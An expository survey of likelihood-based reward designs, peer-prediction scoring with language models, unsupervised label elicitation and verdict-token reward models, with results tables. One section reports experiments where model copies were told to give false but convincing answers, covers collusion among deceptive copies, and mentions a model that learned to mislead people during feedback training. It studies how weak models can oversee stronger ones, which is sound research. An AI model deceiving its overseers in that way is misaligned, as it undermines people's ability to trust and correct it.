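Suppose a model makes two attempts, after which the reference answer has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.002. The average probability is about 40%, and R is its logarithm, −0.91. The average of the two log-probabilities is −3.2, which corresponds to a probability of only 4%. JEPO gives the good attempt a credit of 5.3 and the bad one −0.7. If we instead reward each attempt with its own log-probability minus the other's, the credits are 6.0 and −6.0. When one attempt succeeds, JEPO therefore penalises a failed one much less than this alternative does.

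### A comparison on short answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared all these rewards under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH has about 7,000 mathematics problems with short answers, and DeepScaleR has about 39,000. Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) each have about 50,000 examples, mostly with long answers.

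They used two baselines. One was reinforcement learning with an exact-match verifier, which gave a reward of 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 for anything else. The other was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the reference answer straight after the question, with no reasoning in between.

These are the results for Llama on MATH, with 32 attempts per question during training:

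| Training | Success, greedy | Success, sampled | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 |
| Exact-match reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 |

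For greedy success, the model always writes its most probable next token, while for sampled success it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, so a perplexity of 2.2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

With greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards gave a success rate about one percentage point higher than the exact-match reward, a difference too small to mean much because each figure averages only two runs. With four attempts per question, the exact-match reward gave a higher success rate than the log-probability reward (42.1% against 40.6%). On DeepScaleR with 32 attempts, the log-probability reward did better with Llama (32.4% against 28.6%) and slightly worse with Qwen (37.9% against 38.3%).

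In the other two columns, training with the log-probability gives a much better perplexity than training with the exact-match reward (2.2 against 13.9), but a lower sampled success rate (34.7% against 41.4%).

A small example shows how both can happen while greedy success stays the same. Two models answer ten questions with one-token answers. Model A gives the reference answer a probability of 0.99 on six questions and 0.0001 on the other four. Model B gives it 0.7 on the same six and 0.1 on the other four, where some wrong answer is more probable. Both get 60% with greedy decoding. With sampling, A succeeds 59% of the time and B only 46%. But A's average log-probability is −3.7 and B's is −1.1, because the logarithm heavily penalizes the four reference answers to which A gives almost no probability.

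Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. A log-probability reward teaches the model to leave some probability for every plausible answer, so it is rarely very confident in a wrong one. An exact-match reward hardly distinguishes between giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and a probability of 0.

They tested JEPO only with four attempts per question. Its sampled success was 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points higher than that of the log-probability reward for every combination of model and dataset, as we would expect from a reward that penalises single failures less. Greedy success showed no clear difference, and they concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worth it in their setting.

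### When the reasoning disappears

The results were very different for long answers. These almost never match the reference exactly, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only the perplexity of the reference answers and the length of the reasoning in tokens.

| Training | Llama on proofs: perplexity | Reasoning length | Qwen on Alpaca: perplexity | Reasoning length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
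| None | 3.62 | 474 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.44 | 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

On proofs, the model learned nothing from the probability reward, as the example with 200 tokens would suggest. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, but did so by eliminating the reasoning. The lengths include about five tokens of formatting, so a length of 9 leaves room for a few words at most. A model that learns to predict the reference answer without writing any reasoning is effectively doing supervised fine-tuning.

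The models' behaviour before training partly explains this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions and found that, within each question, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning. It was most predictable straight after the question. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question, so it favours the shortest ones from the start. In mathematics with short answers, the reasoning also shrank at first under log-probability rewards, but it grew back later in training.

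They tried several ways to prevent the collapse. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model and a penalty for reasoning below a minimum length each kept the reasoning long, but made the reference answers less probable. They also tried first training a model to predict reference answers after reasoning it had written itself, so that it would be used to having text before the answer. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

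Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for why the reasoning doesn't recover. The first is that long reasoning may take longer to learn, since it is harder to work out which of several hundred tokens helped. They note that this doesn't explain why the probability reward causes no such dip on short answers, and that if it were right, the length penalty should have worked. The second is that a long answer, unlike a short one, may give the model enough room to think internally while it processes the answer.

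I would add a third possibility, which follows from how the score works. When the model predicts the hundredth token of a proof, it is conditioned on the first 99 tokens of the correct proof. The opening lines often reveal the plan, so separate reasoning adds little after that point. A short answer such as "33" contains no such hints.

Tang and colleagues had more encouraging results on proofs, where JEPO eventually gave the reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that training ran about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. So reasoning may well help with long answers if training uses much more computation. In both studies, though, the evidence on proofs is the likelihood of the reference proof, and a model can get better at predicting that proof without getting better at writing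 correct ones.

*NOVER* (2025) uses a related score that favours longer reasoning by design. With N = 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens), its reasoning perplexity is

exp(−average log-probability of the reference answer / N),

and lower values are better. If the average log-probability is −1, reasoning of 10 tokens gets 1.35 and reasoning of 400 tokens gets 1.15. This should work against the collapse, although the method also pays a bonus to attempts that beat others with fewer tokens.

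The values varied too much between questions for stable training, so *NOVER* uses only their ranks. For tasks with one correct answer, the best attempt gets 1 and the rest get 0. For open-ended tasks, the rewards go down in equal steps. Across seven datasets that include story writing, translation and social reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% after this training and 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who found parity with supervised fine-tuning on perplexity, because *NOVER* evaluated the answers that the models wrote. The results suggest that similar perplexity is weak evidence that two models write equally well.

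### Credit for single tokens

All of these rewards give one number to a whole piece of reasoning, even if only one sentence mattered. *GeneralThinker* keeps the log-probability reward but divides the credit unevenly among the reasoning's tokens. For each token, it takes the log-probability when the prompt includes the correct answer and subtracts the log-probability under the reference model with the ordinary prompt. A token with a large difference fits the correct answer unusually well and gets a little more credit. In the setting that worked best, this changes a token's credit by at most 10%, so it never turns a reward into a penalty.

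The experiments compared rewards on the same data with Qwen2.5 models:

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Exact match | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Log-probability with token credit | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The plain log-probability matched the exact-match reward in mathematics and science and beat it on all four general-question benchmarks. Token credit seems to help further, but more than half of its 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from the AMC 2023 competition, where the increase from 20% to 30% is four more correct answers. Without limits on the size and direction of the changes, token credit reduced the general average to 34.3%. According to the paper, a token may also get credit because it gives the answer away, whether or not it helped to find it.

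### Good answers in other words

A reference answer is one wording among many, so this score, like a plain likelihood, is lower when the model gives more probability to other wordings. This wouldn't change the ranking if every attempt at a question lost the same share of probability, but reasoning also influences how the model phrases its answer, so the share can differ between attempts.

Suppose the stored answer to a question is "1/2". The reasoning in one attempt is correct and uses decimals, so "0.5" then has a probability of 0.85 and "1/2" only 0.1. Another attempt contains an error but happens to end with the fraction, so "1/2" has a probability of 0.9. The faulty attempt's reward is nine times as high if the reward is the probability, and 2.2 higher if it is the log-probability.

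Gupta and Joshi think VeriFree replaces one kind of error with another. Verifier models tend to accept wrong answers, whereas an exact match rejects correct answers written in a different form. To test how much the second error matters, Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers for each question in a mathematics dataset and trained on all of them. Accuracy improved only slightly, but mathematical answers have few possible forms, so the effect should be larger for answers in ordinary prose.

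Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to make the reward depend less on the reference answer's exact wording. They add a small bonus when the model's own answer is less probable than the reference answer after the same reasoning, by no more than a tenth of the reference answer's average token probability. They reason that two answers with about the same probability probably mean the same thing, so the model should be free to use either. The resulting model gave higher likelihoods than RLPR to both the reference answers and reworded versions of them.

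They report that the average over seven benchmarks in logic, code and writing rose from 37.0% with RLPR to 46.5%. Only part of this gain came from the bonus. Without it, their training run scored 42.4% on a set of English logic puzzles, compared with 31.9% for RLPR, and adding the bonus raised the score by just 1.5 points. On a coding test, RLPR scored 59.1%, and their run scored 67.7% without the bonus and 73.2% with it.

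The reward has a more basic problem when a task has many good answers that differ in meaning. If the prompt asks for a letter of condolence, the data contain one such letter, and the reward measures how well the reasoning predicts it. Reasoning that plans a warmer, more personal letter would make the stored one less probable and lose reward. The reward pulls the model towards the stored letter even if that letter is mediocre.

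The procedure removes the model's answer before it computes the score, so it would have to be changed to rank two finished letters. We could leave each letter in the context and measure how probable it makes the stored one. We could also replace the stored letter with any other, even if nobody knows whether that letter is good.

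## How well one answer predicts another when no correct answer is known

When we have several answers to a question and don't know which is right, we can measure how much each one helps a language model predict the others, and rank the answers by the result. The idea began in economics as a way to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could check.

### Paying raters for predictions

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, looked at people who rate restaurants, online sellers or research proposals. Raters may want to be nice or may not bother to form an opinion, and often no later event will show whether they were right. Paying them to agree with each other doesn't help, because a buyer who has a bad experience with a popular seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she would earn more by hiding what happened.

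Their method, peer prediction, instead pays one rater based on how well that rater's report predicts another's. A central system uses the first rater's report to calculate the probability of each possible report from the second. The first rater's payment then depends on the probability assigned to the second rater's actual report. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the payment is the logarithm of that probability.

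Miller and colleagues give an example with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each rater has an 85% chance of a positive experience if it is good and a 45% chance if it is bad. After a negative experience, a rater should expect the second rater's experience to be positive with probability 54%. After a positive one, she should expect 71%. If the system paid for agreement, the unhappy rater would lie, because "positive" is the likelier match. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected payments are

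honest report: 0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29 = −0.75.

Honesty now pays better. (The payments are negative, but adding a constant to all of them changes nothing about the incentives.)

This holds for any probabilities. Let q be the rater's own probabilities for the second report and p the probabilities the system uses. Her expected payment falls short of the best possible one by exactly KL(q, p), the divergence also used as the penalty in reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero only when p equals q, so she expects to earn the most when the system has her true beliefs, which she gives it by reporting honestly. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

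The argument assumes that the system has the probabilities in the example, that the raters agree with them, and that different experiences lead to different predictions about the second rater. It also assumes that the second rater is honest, so the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy.

Other equilibria may give raters higher scores than honest reporting does. If everyone in the example always reports a positive experience, each rater gets log 0.71 = −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. Miller and colleagues list collusion among the limitations of their method.

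### From ratings to written answers

A website can estimate these probabilities for star ratings from its past data. It can't do so for written reviews, since almost every review is new. A language model can supply the missing probabilities. For a question x, the score that answer A earns by predicting answer B is

S(A → B) = log P(B | x, A) − log P(B | x),

which is the pointwise mutual information between the two answers. An answer of no help scores zero.

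If P is the true joint distribution of answers, the average of S over many pairs is the mutual information I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from A alone can have more mutual information with B than A has. Deleting half the sentences of an answer, or making it vaguer, therefore can't raise its average score. Altering an answer doesn't have to lower the score, either. Consistently swapping "true" and "false" loses no information, because a reader who knows about the swap can reverse it.

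A real language model only approximates the true distribution. The average score is then

I(A; B) − (the model's average error in predicting B from A) + (its error in predicting B without A),

where both errors are KL divergences between the true probabilities and the model's. The first error can change when someone degrades A. If a model can't follow a technical argument but understands a vague summary of it, the summary may score higher.

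The table shows made-up log-probabilities for three answers to the question about Australia's capital, each scored alone and after each of the others. The first two answers agree and the third is evasive.

| Answer to predict | Alone | After answer 1 | After answer 2 | After answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. "Canberra, where parliament sits." | −14.0 | | −10.0 | −13.5 |
| 2. "It's Canberra." | −7.0 | −3.0 | | −6.7 |
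| 3. "Australia has several important cities." | −16.0 | −15.5 | −15.7 | |

Answer 1 raises the log-probability of answer 2 by 4.0 and that of answer 3 by 0.5, for a total of 4.5. Answer 2 gets 4.0 + 0.3 = 4.3. Answer 3, the evasive one, gets only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, because knowing it barely helps predict the other two.

### Scoring reviews by other reviews

Lu, Xu and colleagues were the first to use a language model as the predictor in peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024). They put one review of a research paper into the prompt, told the model that it was the second reviewer, and computed the log-probability of a real second review. They proved that if the model's error, measured as a KL divergence, is at most ε, a reviewer can't gain more than ε on average by misreporting.

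Two reviews can predict each other for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a shared writing style. To reduce this effect, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite every review in a standard format before scoring. They also tested a version of the score that includes the reviewed paper's abstract in the prompt, so that a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing to the prediction.

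The tests used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, and about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Token probabilities came from Llama 2 70B. Lu and colleagues degraded reviews by deleting every other sentence or every other point, or by replacing the review with one of something else. All three changes lowered the average score significantly in both datasets.

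They then replaced human reviews of papers with reviews written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Scores fell for both models, and fell more for GPT-3.5, the weaker one. The drop was larger when the prompt included the abstract, which suggests that the generated reviews resembled human ones partly because both summarized the paper. These are differences between averages, so the method may still misjudge many individual reviews.

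### Small experts and deceptive answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Its main question is whether a weak model can supervise much stronger ones that may be trying to deceive it.

The method has three roles. The source is the model whose answer receives the score, S(source → target). The target is another model that answered the same question. The expert is a third model, possibly a tiny one, that supplies the probabilities. Participants take turns as source and target. A separate score rewards experts for accurate probabilities, though the experiments didn't use it. Before the real question, the expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with answers from both participants, here named Alice and Bob, so the expert can learn how they tend to answer.

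If all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, as long as there are many participants and experts from the same population and there is a limit to how much their beliefs differ.

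The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, drawn from tests such as MATH, MMLU and ARC. Qiu and colleagues made every question open-ended and used the correct answers only to check the results. With Mistral-7B as the expert, Llama 3.1 models with 405 billion parameters tended to score above those with 70 billion, which tended to score above those with 8 billion.

In the deception experiments, some copies of one model were told to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The expert models used for peer prediction had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the same small models also acted as ordinary judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The judges' ratings were worse than random guesses at identifying deception when the answering models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still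 worked when the answering models were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising trend with a courtroom analogy. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from an informant, but a juror who cannot has to rely on the informant, so an honest one helps a lot and a dishonest one does serious harm.

The picture is less tidy when the goal is to identify correct answers. This table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

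| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than ordinary judging with the small models but worse with the larger ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues correctly point out that a yes-or-no outcome lowers the correlation even for a perfect score, but the maximum is still about 0.8 if scores follow a bell curve and half the answers are correct. This limit also can't explain a negative correlation. Averaging over whole domains gives a stronger correlation of 0.50, which is useful for comparing models but not for choosing between two answers.

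Another test compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. The honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on 79% of questions when the expert was a 360-million-parameter model. The honest copy of Mistral-7B scored higher on 53% when the expert was also Mistral-7B. Experts smaller than the copies did not always give better results, though. The honest copy scored higher on 81% of questions with a Qwen2.5-7B expert and much smaller copies, but on only 44% with a Qwen2.5-3B expert and larger copies.

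In a coherent joint distribution, pointwise mutual information is the same in both directions, so two participants who only predict each other should always tie. The theorem is consistent with this because it compares the scores one participant would get by being honest and by being deceptive, not the scores of two participants. These two copies probably get different scores because of inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, like those that separated the forward and backward scores earlier. The inconsistencies may be a useful signal, but the theorem doesn't explain why they should favour honesty.

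### Training with peer prediction

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it using DPO on 120,000 pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller than the Llama model.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pairs chosen by a judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, but the answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so a method that favoured the majority could have done well on the same data.

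Peer prediction also takes more computation than using a judge. For the full question set, Qiu and colleagues estimate 20 to 80 GPU hours with two 8-billion-parameter participants and one 7-billion-parameter expert, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge of the same size.

### Labels that predict one another

The same principle can apply to labels instead of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and look for the best way to label each one true or false. The mutual predictability of a set of labels is

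the sum over i of log P(label i | claim i, all other claims with their labels).

The model predicts each label well from the other labelled examples when the labels seem to follow a single rule that it can recognise. If a few labels contradict that rule, the model predicts those labels poorly.

Labelling every claim "true" also makes each label easy to predict from the others. The mutual information between labels would be zero, because a label that never changes leaves no uncertainty to remove. But mutual predictability can still be high, because it doesn't subtract the probability of the label alone. Wen and colleagues therefore penalize contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time, usually keeping a change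 only if the total score improves.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability with the joint log-probability of all the labels. By the chain rule, the joint log-probability conditions each label only on the earlier ones, while mutual predictability conditions each label on all the others. The paper argues that the two roughly agree for large sets of weakly related labels, because the model soon has enough examples that further ones hardly change its predictions.

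Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from four sources and compared their accuracy:

| Task | Labels from the algorithm | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | | 65.5% | 65.2% |
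| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | | 77.0% |

On the first, second and fourth tasks, the model did almost as well without correct labels as with them. On the third, it slightly beat the version trained on crowdworkers' labels. For the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the algorithm brought out an ability that training on their labels couldn't have produced.

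In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the algorithm with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a chatbot. A separate reward model built on Claude 4 Opus scored this chatbot about the same on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

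The algorithm's labels also worked better than correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithm's mistakes fit the model's existing concept of the task. If so, the score measures agreement with that concept, and its reliability depends on how accurate the concept is.

### Shared errors

If both agreeing answers in the three-answer example had said Sydney, the table could have had the same numbers. Peer prediction rewards participants for honestly reporting their beliefs, which can be false. Groups of people also share false beliefs. Lu and colleagues mention that many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's most famous city. One known remedy is to ask people what they think others will say, then pick the answer that is more popular than predicted.

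Qiu and colleagues argue in partial defence that a participant who understands a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, so a correct answer can help to predict a wrong one. This is more plausible for mathematics, where an error has a visible cause, than for isolated facts. Their results fit that pattern, with a correlation between average score and accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models disagree less about how scientific questions will be answered. Shared misconceptions could also explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, but the experiments don't test this.

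### Collusion and dishonest majorities

Under the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, yet the raters who always reported a positive experience scored higher than honest ones. This is possible because the theorem assumes that the expert's probabilities reflect the strategy participants actually use. If they all say "positive" every time, the report adds no information and the score is zero. The system in the ratings example instead keeps using probabilities that are right only for honest raters. A small language model is probably somewhere in between, since it can pick up habits from the three earlier questions in its prompt but may not fully account for them.

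When Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive, the outcome depended on the expert. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

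To address the objection that the method only finds the majority, Qiu and colleagues tested participants from different model families, and also equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts still detected deception better than large ones in both cases. The trend also held for a model that was not instructed to lie but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Qiu and colleagues add that majority voting can't handle long written answers and always ties when two participants disagree. These results and arguments make simple similarity a less likely explanation, but they don't solve collusion, which remains an open problem because the paper's theorems only cover a participant who lies alone.

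### Copied style and irrelevant features

Mutual information counts everything two answers share. If two chatbots both open with "Great question!", each opening makes the other more predictable. The data processing inequality is a drawback here, because removing the phrase can lower the average score but never raise it. Rewriting the answers in a standard style, as Lu and colleagues did, removes such overlaps but may also remove useful details.

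Labels have a similar weakness, because the most predictable rule may have nothing to do with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. Their algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing in the data indicated this personal preference.

A feature that is obvious to the model but wrong for the task is more worrying. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods on this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced Wen and colleagues' algorithm with a similar one that needs less compute. It labels examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as the examples in the prompt. Earlier work had found the two algorithms about equally accurate.

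Canavan and colleagues paired right and wrong mathematical solutions and stated in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts.

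Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against. Wen and colleagues accept part of this point, and still want humans to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

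### How many reports are enough?

Without a language model, one has to estimate the link between two participants from their reports on many tasks. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) asked how many tasks this takes. They looked for payments whose average exactly equals some measure of mutual information, whatever the true distribution is. The measure must be zero when reports are independent and never rise when someone degrades a report.

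The ordinary mutual information in this section's formulas fails at any fixed number of tasks. With three or fewer pairs of reports, the only measure that works is always zero. With four or five pairs and yes-or-no reports, exactly one useful measure exists, apart from rescaling. It is based on the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which is P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes). Other measures become possible with six pairs. If the number of tasks can vary, a measure based on a different scoring rule needs fewer than three tasks on average.

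Language models seem to avoid these limits because they supply the probabilities that would otherwise be estimated from reports, so S(A → B) needs only one pair of answers. However, the exact guarantee is lost because the score includes the model's errors.

### Scoring without a second participant

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) runs one model several times on the same task, instead of using a peer, to measure how much its answers reveal about the task. They reveal at least as much about the task as about another participant's answers. For example, if the task is a random bit and each run reports it correctly 90% of the time, one report has a mutual information of 0.37 nats with the bit, but two reports have only 0.22 nats with each other because either can be wrong.

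In the simpler of two versions, the model answers the same task twice. If the two answers differ, the reward is −1. If they match, the model answers randomly chosen new tasks until one of those answers matches the original, and the reward is the number of new tasks minus 1. A model that always gives the same answer gets a match on the first new task, so its reward is 0. A model whose answers are consistent on each task but differ between tasks gets a higher reward. Robertson proves that the average reward equals a measure called Pearson information in this version and ordinary mutual information in the second. Neither version requires a language model's probabilities.

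The number of runs is random and has no upper limit, and the model's behaviour must stay the same throughout. Consistent mistakes are not penalised, so a model that swapped Canberra and Sydney in every answer would receive the same average reward. A critic also has to decide which answers count as matching. If only identical texts count, two long answers will almost never match, so finding a match could take an enormous number of runs. A looser rule needs fewer runs, but it discards any information about the task that distinguishes the answers it treats as the same.

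## The probability of a verdict after reading the answers

The verdict-token reward, unlike most of the scores so far, comes from asking the model directly to judge answers. We put the prompt, one or two finished answers and an instruction into the context, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to a word such as "Yes" or "A". A model trained to give such verdicts is a generative reward model in the narrow sense.

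Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, score one solution at a time:

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?").

In the pairwise form, the context contains two answers, and the reward for the first is the probability of "A". *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes both forms in an early commercial use. The social network Nextdoor needed subject lines for its emails, and users clicked less on lines from ChatGPT than on the first few words of the post. The team trained a model on click data to predict which of two lines would do better, and sent the one the model picked. Visits to the site rose by 1%.

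Unlike the probability of the answer itself, the probability of a verdict doesn't automatically fall as the answer gets longer, and it isn't divided among different wordings of the same answer.

A model can word the same verdict in several ways. Suppose that after one answer it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.05, with the other 0.40 on words such as "The" or "Correct". After a second answer, it gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.30. The raw probability of "Yes" ranks the second answer higher, even though "No" is also far more likely after that answer. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) divides the probability of a verdict word by the total probability of both verdict words. In this example, that gives "Yes" 0.92 after the first answer and 0.67 after the second, which reverses the ranking.

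### A scalar head that is already there

A token's logit is its row of the unembedding matrix multiplied by the hidden representation h. Softmax divides by the same sum for every token, so the sum cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [P("Yes") / P("No")] = ⟨u_Yes, h⟩ − ⟨u_No, h⟩ = ⟨u_Yes − u_No, h⟩.

The right-hand side has the same form as the scalar-head reward ⟨u, h⟩, with the difference between two rows as u. In a toy model, suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), the "Yes" row is (1.0, 0.2, 0.4) and the "No" row is (0.3, 0.9, −0.2). The logits are 2.0 and −0.4, so the log-odds are 2.4. The difference between the rows is (0.7, −0.7, 0.6), and its inner product with h is also 2.4.

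So every language model already has a scalar head for each pair of words in its vocabulary. The two designs differ mostly in where training starts. A newly added head has to learn from preference data which direction in h means "good". But the difference between the "Yes" and "No" rows already separates contexts where people write "Yes" from those where they write "No", and the instruction makes that distinction relevant to the answer.

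The boundary is blurry in practice. The baseline that Zhang and colleagues call discriminative takes its score from the logit of a special vocabulary token, so it also uses a row of the output matrix. The only differences are that the context contains no question asking for a verdict and the token is not an ordinary word.

In the pairwise form, h depends on both answers at once. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) points out that under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a verdict equal the difference between two rewards. A pairwise model doesn't have to satisfy this, so its preferences can be circular, unlike a scalar head's. Circular preferences may fit some judges better, but they make it harder to rank the answers.

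### Ratings and the rest of the distribution

A verdict can also be a number. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate answers from 1 to 9 and compared the most probable rating with the probability-weighted average.

Suppose one answer gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while another gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. When Llama-3.1-8B rated answers one at a time, 35% of the pairs in RewardBench tied on the most probable rating, and the average picked the better answer in 69% of those. Across models, datasets and prompt formats, the average was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

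*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model on the whole distribution of ratings. The training raises the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. In the example above, this chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, and the remaining 0.36 is the chance of a tie. The ratings are ordinary tokens, so this model also needs no added head. With 32 billion parameters, it averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

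### GRAM's two stages

GRAM, by Wang and colleagues, is the most thorough study of verdict tokens produced without written reasoning. It trains a model in two stages, and only the second needs preference labels.

In the first stage, the model learns to write two responses to the same prompt, one after the other. By the chain rule, the loss is

−log P(y_a, y_b | x) = −log P(y_a | x) − log P(y_b | x, y_a).

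The second term is the probability of one answer given another, as in peer prediction, but here the model trains on it instead of using it as a score. Nothing in this stage indicates which response is better, but Wang and colleagues argue that predicting the second response from the first still teaches the model how responses to the same prompt relate to each other.

Their ablations give this some support. Skipping the first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 percentage points, and keeping it but not training on the second response lowered the score by 1.9 points. Another test used only 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. A reward model trained on those alone reached 56.5%. Adding a first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs raised this to 67.4% when the pairs contained no summaries, and to 74.7% when they contained only summaries.

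In the second stage, the model learns to predict "A" or "B" from human preference labels. This is ordinary next-token training, except that it uses label smoothing.

### Label smoothing and the Bradley-Terry loss

Plain training would push the probability of the correct verdict towards 1. With label smoothing, the target is a probability of 1 − ε for the correct verdict and ε for the other one. If "A" is correct, the loss for one pair is

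L = −(1 − ε) log P("A") − ε log P("B").

Let d be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". If we consider only these two tokens, then P("A") = σ(d) and P("B") = σ(−d). Since log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(d) + εd.

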